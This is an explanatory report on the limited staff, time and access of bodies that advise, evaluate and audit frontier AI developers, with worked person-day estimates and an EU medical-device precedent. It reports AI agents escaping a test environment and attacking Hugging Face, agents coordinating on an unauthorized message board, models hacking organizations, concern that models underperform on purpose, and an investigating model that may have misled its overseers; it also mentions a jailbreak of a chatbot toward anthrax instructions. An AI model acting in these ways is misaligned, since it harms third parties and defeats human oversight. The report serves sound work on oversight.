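# Capacity constraints on expert advisory and audit bodies overseeing AI developers

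## Who oversees AI developers and what limits their capacity

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Small groups of experts advise on, test and audit what these companies build. Some sit on government panels or company boards, and others work for nonprofit testing groups, government institutes or private audit firms. What such a group can check depends on its power and access. It also depends on whether the group has qualified people with time to do the work, though this gets less attention.

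The question of what limits overseers' capacity became pressing in 2026, when security incidents were followed by new pledges and laws that rely on outside evaluators. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and policy advocates who have criticized OpenAI's restructuring. The same month, Anthropic said its own models had hacked three organizations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic then announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff, and on September 29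 executives of six companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two new California laws: one sets standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems, and the other creates a registry of evaluators.

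### Advice, evaluation and audit

An adviser gives an opinion, often on material others have gathered. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. According to NPR, researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. Some evaluations measure skill in areas such as hacking or biology, and others test for bad behavior, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned.

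An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. It may include evaluations, but it covers much more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even a rigorous test of a model in isolation cannot establish whether the company's safety claims are true. A thief might steal the model, managers might ignore a warning, or a system used only inside the company might cause harm. To cover those risks, an auditor needs governance records, staff interviews and information about how the company trains its models and allocates its computing power.

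Press accounts often call people who carry out audits or evaluations "evaluators". "Assessor" is the neutral word for anyone who does either, whatever body employs them.

### Five kinds of body

| Kind of body | Example | Main work | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public expert panel | EU Scientific Panel | Advises regulators | No, but it can send a formal alert |
| Company board committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews the company's safety decisions and practices | Yes, at that company |
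| Independent evaluator | METR | Tests models | No |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and advises policymakers | No |
| Licensed private auditor | An IVO under California's new law | Audits | No such power reported |

The EU's panel is the newest of the public bodies. The European Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026, to support enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Their subjects include systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel mainly advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also request information and formally alert the Office to a possible risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific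 Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office decides what happens after an alert.

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power of the five. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). But most of what the committee reviews comes from the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

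METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests models, including some that developers have not yet released. It has no authority over developers, who can postpone a launch because of its findings or go ahead anyway. NPR reports that no law requires developers to hire an outside evaluator, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar testing from inside government, before and after release, and reports its findings to ministers and allied governments. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, noted early on that AISI is not a regulator and that its results serve as early warnings of harm but do not certify a system as safe. Developers submit models voluntarily. Britain's AI minister has defended that arrangement but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing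 Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The licensed auditor's role is the hardest to describe because it is still being defined. An IVO's staff would audit developers, and under current practice developers hire their own auditors. California's governor has asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. Until the state decides, nobody can confidently estimate how many people an IVO will need.

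### What supervisory capacity means

Supervisory capacity, a much narrower measure than headcount, is the amount of competent, conflict-free checking that a body can finish in time to inform a decision.

Competence is specific to the task, so a specialist in computer security adds little to a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list the skills a proper evaluation may need. According to Jefferson Public Radio, these cover privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety. A body can fill every post and still have nobody qualified to assess a particular question. Conflicts of interest further reduce the number of available experts, since a member who withdraws from a matter because of a conflict contributes no work on it. Timing is the strictest requirement, because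 an assessment finished a week after a model's launch can't inform the decision to launch it, even if the work is excellent and may well help with the next model.

Capacity is easy to confuse with four other things that a body might lack.

Legal power is the authority to demand or forbid something, while access is the practical ability to reach a developer's models, records and staff. Overseers have one without the other more often than one might expect. In the spring of 2026 the EU had both a law and an enforcement office, but its officials still could not get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company by then. More experts in Brussels would not have sped up those talks.

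A body's independence depends on its ties to the companies it checks. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but according to NPR, it discloses that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, which will supply Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. A large consultancy can presumably find enough people, so the doubt is whether those people would be free to report bad news. Conflicts of interest also reduce capacity, because work by conflicted reviewers does not count as independent oversight, but a body without conflicts may still have too few members or too little time to do the work.

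Funding increases an oversight body's capacity only once the body has hired suitable people and put them on the right work, and much can go wrong before then.

### Staff without access, and access without staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is about as well equipped as any public body in this field. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of national computing facilities, but these resources do not guarantee access to models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first submitting it to AISI for testing, although it gave access to similar American organizations, according to a Financial Times story summarized in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the company had left the institute out, and it has not confirmed why.

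AISI clearly had enough testing capacity in general, because it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. Hiring more assessors would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might hold back their next models as well. The EU's cybersecurity agency fared only a little better. Bloomberg found that it got the older Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic first raised the idea, and that it did not get 5.1. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had identified the weakness in July. It credited AISI with world-class technical capacity and called for a separate regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

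OpenAI's committee, by contrast, seems to have strong formal access but too little staff. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a right to use the company's research and models and to talk to its employees, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every board meeting of the for-profit company. The nonprofit can also afford staff, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. But the committee consists of part-time board members, one of whom, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also holds a government post. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants.

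The committee is the closest public example of an overseer that has access but lacks people with time to use it, though this is unproven. The agreement under which OpenAI must supply the nonprofit with staff is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders cannot see. The committee has also used its power. Kolter testified in a 2026 trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. A right of access also does not guarantee that anyone tells the committee what matters. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on June 27, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required." Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about it. If it did not, the committee lacked information, and a larger staff would have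 helped only by asking the right question in time.

### From missing days to missed findings

Capacity matters because it limits how much an oversight body can check. It can be measured in person-days, each being one person's work for one working day. A body with fewer person-days must examine fewer matters or examine each one less deeply. It then finds problems later, perhaps after release, or relies on the developer's account of things it was supposed to check independently.

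OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard in the field suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, so a team of fixed size had only a fifth of the suggested minimum person-days. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment, NPR reports. It was short of time rather than staff, but either shortage has much the same effect on what a team can finish. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that studies model capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

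The evidence on audit depth is less direct. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels they take less for granted, and at the top level they could rule out serious deception by the company, which no one can yet do. Brundage and colleagues define these levels by access and method and do not mention staffing, so the link to person-days is an inference, though a fairly safe one because checking a claim takes longer than reading it. They also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. A slow audit may therefore describe a model that has since changed.

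A report can also be thin because the evaluator is holding back to keep access to an AI company, and a larger staff would not fix that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, has heard evaluators say they must be careful if they want the companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

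A late or shallow check does not show on its own that a body is short of people. A more useful test is to ask what an additional qualified person, with no conflicts of interest and time available, would have changed. For Mythos 5.1, that person would have changed nothing. SecureBio could probably have covered more in its four days with a bigger team, though more people would not have made some tests run faster. OpenAI's committee might have gained the most, if the information was there to find. Quantifying any of these effects requires an estimate of how many person-days the job needed.

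## Estimating how much expert time an audit needs

Brundage and colleagues estimate how long audits of different depths would last and what they would cost, but they don't convert either figure into person-days. A body that needs a staffing number has to produce its own, for example by estimating the labor in each step of an audit and multiplying the total by the number of audits that model releases, incidents and laws will require in a year. Every input is uncertain, but the exercise shows which ones affect the estimate most.

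### The steps of an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose a workflow that runs from scoping and access through evidence gathering, analysis and verification to a report, followed by monitoring. When estimating staffing, it helps to split evidence gathering into documents, interviews and tests, which need different people, and to count the developer's reply as a separate step.

Scoping determines which claims the auditor will check and against what criteria. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Each would be checked in the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, which makes twelve areas. Having several models adds to the work. A developer may have research models, previews for partners and versions built for single customers,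 and an audit of the best-known product can miss a riskier one. Scoping also takes longer than in a mature field, because no detailed set of audit criteria is generally accepted yet and the team must write or adapt some of its own.

Arranging access takes time because assessors need contracts, confidentiality terms, user accounts and secure laptops. Security rules also add hours to later steps. If assessors may read a document only at the developer's office and may not copy it, they have to go back whenever they want to check a detail. They may also have to wait for additional data they request, and they lose that time unless someone has planned other work for them.

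The时间 spent on documents depends on how many there are, but even more on how thoroughly the auditor checks them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Reading one might take a day, while tracing its claims back to test logs and decision records could take weeks. Interview time is easier to estimate. Each interview also needs preparation, notes and follow-up, and a second interviewer nearly doubles the expert time. Interviews are hard to cut because they are one of the main ways to learn whether staff follow the written policy.

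The expert time needed for testing varies the most. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues), which compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, describes the work behind a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks for a model. A subject expert first chooses or writes the tasks. Engineers then prepare the data and connect the testing software to the model, which can take substantial effort, before anyone judges the results. A body that reuses its tests saves much of this labor, at least until models become too capable for them. However, past experience may be a poor guide to the hours needed. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations so far have tested versions of a model through an API, a connection for sending it queries, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Auditors who examine those systems have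 more to learn before they can start testing.

During analysis, assessors work out what the evidence supports. They must confirm that the model they tested matches the one the company uses, and consider whether the tested model underperformed on purpose. Brundage and colleagues also want records good enough for another auditor to repeat the work, so assessors have to write up their procedures and judgments as they go.

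The developer then gets a chance to correct errors and supply missing context. The amount of work depends on how many findings the developer disputes and how much it wants to redact. The auditor may also have to write two versions of the final report, a full one for the developer's board and perhaps regulators, and a redacted one for the public.

### How depth raises the demand

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and expect the higher levels to need more time, talent and access. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

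| Level | Length | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some internal information | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff from several departments | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
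| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, all relevant staff and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Much of the extra work at AAL-2 comes from checking the company's claims directly. At AAL-1, an auditor runs tests, reads the documents the company provides and interviews a few key people. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described, checks most or all of the safety case, and compares release checklists with what happened. The lead auditor may also have to coordinate subcontracted specialists in security or biology.

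AAL-3 changes the kind of staffing an audit needs as well as the amount. Auditors would review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happened, over several years. The work would have no end date, so an audit body could not move the same people to another developer after finishing a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best.

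If one person-day costs an assumed $2,000 including overheads, and the whole budget goes on labor, the budget for an AAL-1 audit would pay for roughly 150 to 300 person-days, and the budget for an AAL-2 audit would pay for 500 or more. These are probably overestimates, since computing can take a large share of the budget.

### What sets the calendar

When an audit is due can determine whether enough experts are available to do it. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of checks to how fast things change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. New releases, major training runs and serious incidents would each trigger a separate review, and software would monitor day-to-day changes.

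Releases are the hardest of these to plan for, because the developer chooses the date and can move it. Assessments may also shift to earlier in development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm before release, during training or internal testing. If developers accept that argument, assessors will have to check each model at several points in development, which will take more time per model.

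Incidents happen without warning and vary widely in size. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed independent investigations into what the agents did and which parts of their training caused it. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

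Legal deadlines are at least predictable. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

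The law's requirements suggest how auditors will spend their time. By the same January date, a developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. Most of this work involves documents and interviews. The law does not expressly require auditors to run their own tests on models, so a compliance audit could involve much less testing than Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

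Other provisions could raise or lower the total. Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but developers may require them to read these on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," and early auditors will have to work out what that means for frontier AI. If a federal law with equivalent audit requirements exists by then, the state can accept compliance with it, which could save a developer from a second audit on the same subject.

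Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. This requirement does not trigger an audit, so a body that wants to investigate such incidents must set aside time for them.

### Why hiring cannot restore a lost week

Some outside testers now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and a rate limit caps how much they can send through it. Larger tests are also using more computing power, which makes some too expensive to run.

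With three weeks or less of access, evaluators can look for obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom software around the model or repeat failed tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). This usually limits them to tests they prepared in advance. Longer access periods require more supervision from the developer's staff and may delay a release.

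A body can make up for a short window with a bigger team only for work that people can divide among themselves. Suppose a set of tests needs 12 person-days of divisible work, and then six days of queries at the maximum rate the developer allows. Three assessors would take four days for the first part and ten days in total. Twelve assessors would take one day for the first part and seven in total. No team could finish in less than six days, so a four-day window rules out the full set of tests, whatever the team's size. If a second group shares the connection equally, the six days of queries become twelve.

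The numbers are invented, but they show how the remedy depends on the bottleneck. If the divisible work is the bottleneck, the body needs to add people or prepare earlier. If the queries are the bottleneck, it needs a higher rate limit, a private connection or an earlier start, which only the developer can grant. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive tests all result from companies providing access voluntarily.

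Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against governments. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole audit.

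### The workload of the Hugging Face investigation

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented example of how much material a small team may have to review. OpenAI let three people investigate on its premises: two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who was under contract to METR. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the inquiry almost day by day.

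About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

Late and incomplete data accounted for more of the extra days than slow reading did. The team started with about 80 transcripts and got the full set of messages late on the last day of the first visit. By the second visit it had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, and the team had to redo much of its earlier analysis, which would not have fit in a plan that allowed time only for reading.

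Three people working for six days could not have read all 70,000 messages and files. At an assumed minute per item, that would take about 1,167 hours, or 146 eight-hour person-days. They had 18 person-days, which is only 216 hours even at twelve hours a day. A minute per item is also optimistic, because many messages made no sense without the surrounding conversation and some of the items were long computer files.

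The transcripts would take much longer to read. Many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If the average transcript was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one. Reading all 1,300 would take 16,250 person-days, or about 74 years for one assessor.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts for specific behaviors, such as attempts to deceive people, and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI raised its rate limit for them from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. At two million tokens per transcript, the twelve searches would have taken about 13 hours at the original limit and a little over one hour at the final one.

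The AI agents shifted the bottleneck to checking their work. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take a person more than four days to read at two minutes a page. The investigators did not have time to absorb much of the final results from three of the twelve searches. METR warns that the agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and that other errors probably remain. The investigating agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them.

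The three investigators still thought it would have been "completely infeasible" to do a similar investigation in that time without AI. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, called the result a "slop-vestigation," according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained of "completely inadequate human time." AI made an investigation possible, but three people could not check enough of its work to be confident in all of it.

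The 18 person-days also understate the labor. The team wrote and revised much of its report away from OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times between August 2 and August 24. Four weeks passed between the first evening on site and publication. The scope was also narrow, leaving out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how its training had produced the behavior, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

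### A year's demand in a hypothetical body

This example uses an invented body with twelve assessors who oversee five frontier developers. Each year, every developer needs an audit, a check of each of its four releases, and an investigation of one incident. The figures are assumptions chosen to show the method, and a real body should replace them with data from its own records as soon as it has some.

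The annual audit takes 200 person-days, divided as follows:

| Step | Assumed work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2 people for 5 days | 10 |
| Access | 2 people for 5 days | 10 |
| Documents | 160 documents at 2 hours each | 40 |
| Interviews | 20 interviews, 2 people, half a day each | 20 |
| Tests | 4 people for 15 days | 60 |
| Analysis | 3 people for 10 days | 30 |
| Developer's reply | 2 people for 5 days | 10 |
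| Report | 2 people for 10 days | 20 |
| **Total** | | **200** |

Each release takes 60 person-days and each incident takes 40. Auditing one developer therefore takes 200 + (4 × 60) + 40 = 480 person-days a year, and auditing five takes 2,400.

Twelve assessors who each work 220 days a year provide 2,640 person-days, 240 more than the 2,400 the work requires. But assessors also train, attend meetings, recruit colleagues and write budgets. If these tasks take a quarter of their time, 1,980 person-days remain, and the body is 420 short. Utilization, the work demanded divided by the working time available for it, rises from 91% to 121%. These figures assume that nobody resigns and that the body sets aside no spare time for work that arrives all at once.

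Releases account for half of the demand, so errors in estimating them affect the total most. One more release per developer would add 300 person-days. A manager could almost close the gap without hiring anyone by cutting each release check from 60 person-days to 40, which would save 400, but every release would then get a third less scrutiny. A body should record such a cut as a reduction in what it checks, because readers can't see it from the total alone.

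The number of people an audit needs depends as much on the time allowed as on the total work. An audit that takes 60 person-days needs three people if they have 20 working days, six if they have ten, and 15 if the developer allows only four. Fifteen is more than the whole staff, and the limits on testing described above would still apply.

Audit depth could change the result even more. At the assumed $2,000 a day, 200 person-days fall within the range for an AAL-1 audit. If the body moved all five annual audits to AAL-2 at 500 person-days each, total demand would rise to 3,900 person-days, almost twice what its staff can supply. Legislators who ask for deeper audits without paying for more assessors may get fewer audits, or audits that are called deeper but aren't.

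This bottom-up method gives a much lower figure than one published estimate. Stein and colleagues suggested in 2024 that public bodies in jurisdictions as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They called their figures rough and counted a wider range of work, including monitoring. A national body would also probably oversee more than five companies. Adjusting the hypothetical numbers would not settle a gap this large. Better evidence would have to come from bodies that record their hours.

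Using a single total also means assuming that any assessor can do any task. Suppose 15 of the 60 person-days for each release must go to tests of dangerous biological capabilities. With 20 releases a year, biologists would have to supply 300 person-days. One biologist has 165 days available after training and administration, enough for 11 of the 20 releases. Hiring more cybersecurity experts would improve the body's overall utilization, but the other nine releases would still not be tested for dangerous biological capabilities.

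## Finding qualified people without conflicts of interest

A second biologist would cover the other nine releases, but few people could fill the post. Candidates need to understand both pathogens and AI models, accept the pay, have no stake in the developer and be free when the model arrives. In the summer of 2026, METR offered salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggled to hire enough researchers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, blamed a lack of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

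### The skills an audit team needs

Machine-learning engineers run the tests and work out whether a model is hiding an ability. Security specialists examine how well the developer protects its models from theft and judge how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. Biologists decide whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone make it. A team also needs people trained in audit method, who can sample records, trace a claim to its source and document the work so that someone else can check it. Lawyers establish what the developer promised, what the law requires and what the auditor may publish.

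One test can require several of these skills. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct questions, so they used a custom algorithm. Writing such an algorithm takes machine-learning skill, but only someone who knows the biology can tell whether the resulting instructions would work.

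People who can test a model often have no experience of auditing a company. Accountants and safety inspectors know how to check records, but few have studied how developers train frontier models. Faveri, Auld and Renckens point out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (2024) that professional auditors must learn to use AI in their own work while also learning to audit it. They warn policymakers not to assume there will be enough auditors for the audits in current and future rules.

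Much of the technical skill is inside the companies that need auditing. Anthropic described this problem when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI accountability. It wrote that the talent for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) "currently resides within private AI labs," according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024).

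This is probably because people learn to test frontier models by working with them, and developers have the newest models, the internal records and the staff who produced both. They also have the computing power, which NTIA noted was concentrated in the largest companies and some elite universities. An outsider can learn a lot from public models, but has little chance to practice on an unreleased one or to see how a company decides that it is safe.

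As a result, former employees of the developers run many of the bodies that check them. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's technical chief, led OpenAI's governance team, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Miles Brundage, lead author of the four assurance levels, led policy research at OpenAI before he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which designs standards for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR has listed experience at a frontier developer as a bonus in its job postings. Barring everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude some of the field's most experienced people.

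### How the pool shrinks

"The AI universe is a very small one," the law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin (2026) in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. An advisory or audit body can hire only a fraction of the people with the right skills.

Oversight bodies lose some candidates over pay. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but a nonprofit has no shares to offer, and shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth far more than a salary. Government bodies usually have even less freedom to match a private offer. A body can recruit people who will accept less money because they care about the work, but it would be unwise to base a staffing plan on every candidate doing so.

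Conflicts of interest rule out more candidates. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that technical assessors may come from AI companies and still own shares that they can't sell until a set period has passed. These candidates may be willing to sell but unable to. Recent employment is a separate problem, because former employees may have to assess decisions that they or their friends made. Only time or a change of assignment can fix that.

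Some work also requires clearance to see sensitive material. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon may involve information that a government restricts by nationality or background check, and the check can take longer than the test. Bodies that don't handle such material don't need clearance, but they may have to leave some questions to others.

Finally, the person must be available when the work is scheduled. Developers give little notice, and the best-known evaluators already have commitments. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR's website listed 25 technical staff in November. If all six were among them, Anthropic was using nearly a quarter of METR's listed technical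 staff.

The table below uses invented figures to show how these steps combine for one specialty at one developer.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Competent in the specialty | | 400 |
| Willing to work for the pay offered | One half | 200 |
| No shares in the developer or recent job there | One half | 100 |
| Able to get clearance | Three fifths | 60 |
| Available on the date | One quarter | 15 |

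In this example, waiving every conflict would double the final number to 30. A pay offer that persuaded all 400 people would do the same if the later shares stayed constant, but they probably wouldn't. The people persuaded by higher pay would include many current employees of developers, who would then fail the conflict check. A body should therefore count how many candidates it loses at each step before deciding what to change. If it loses most of them because they are unavailable, a longer notice period from the developer might bring in more assessors than a raise would.

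### Staff, money and pay

Evaluators are small organizations. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. It also included Apollo Research and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, among the "small third-party groups" but gave no headcount for either.

| Body | Staff | Money |
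|---|---|---|
| METR | About 20 (October 2024), about 35 (summer 2026), fewer than 50 full-time (October 2026) | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024; about $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | — | About $10 million a year (September 2026) |
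| Vals AI | Eight at the start of 2026, about 30 by October | $40 million funding round (August 2026) |

METR's earliest figure comes from one of its own job postings, *Head of People*. Vals AI is a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries. The American center does testing similar to the British institute's. The figure for the center's budget comes from *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, so it deserves some caution. Mint also reports that the British institute received £240 million from the government in 2025. That sum may cover several years of the institute's annual budget, so adding it to the annual figure could count the same money twice.

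A developer with only 2,000 employees has at least 40 for every METR employee. Most of a developer's staff write software, sell products or run data centers, so an auditor doesn't need to match its headcount. Comparing an audit team with the company's own risk assessors would be more useful, but developers seldom publish how many they have.

Koivula and Tlaie put the 2025 capital spending of the top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. The lowest figure is more than 250 times what donors promised METR in six months.

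At the earlier assumption of $2,000 per person-day, $10 million a year would pay for 5,000 person-days, or about 23 assessors who each work 220 days, with nothing left for computing, buildings or managers. Even that estimate may be too high, because a METR salary of $503,000 over 220 days comes to almost $2,290 a day before benefits and overheads. A more typical METR researcher is paid less. *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a METR job posting from March 2026, gave a range of $250,000 to $450,000.

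Auditors who don't work on frontier models earn far less. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Auditor*, a vendor's career guide and so a weak source, gives a US median of $130,000 to $188,000 for people who check companies' AI controls against published standards. If those figures are roughly right, METR is competing with developers for its researchers, and a body that budgets for ordinary auditors' salaries won't be able to hire such researchers.

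Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the team at Anthropic is much too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Krell is judging from outside, but three investigators could not check all the evidence from a single incident at OpenAI, so six seem unlikely to be able to cover a whole company. They could do a good job on a few chosen questions.

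### What happened with medical devices

The European Union's medical device rules are the closest precedent for a law that requires outside checks before enough qualified checkers exist. All but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organization that a national authority has designated to assess devices and their makers. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2017, set stricter requirements for devices and required notified bodies to qualify again, including those that had certified devices for years.

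Authorities issued the first new designation in January 2019, about 20 months after the regulation entered into force. Manufacturers were supposed to start following the new rules in May 2020, but legislators delayed that date by a year because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Even after the delay, authorities had designated only about 20 bodies when the rules began to apply in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old system.

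The queue grew, and in January 2023 the European Commission proposed a second, longer delay and published figures to justify it. By then, 36 notified bodies had been designated. As of October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Almost 23,000 certificates from the old system were still valid, but about 17,000 of them would expire in the first five months of 2024. The notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then.

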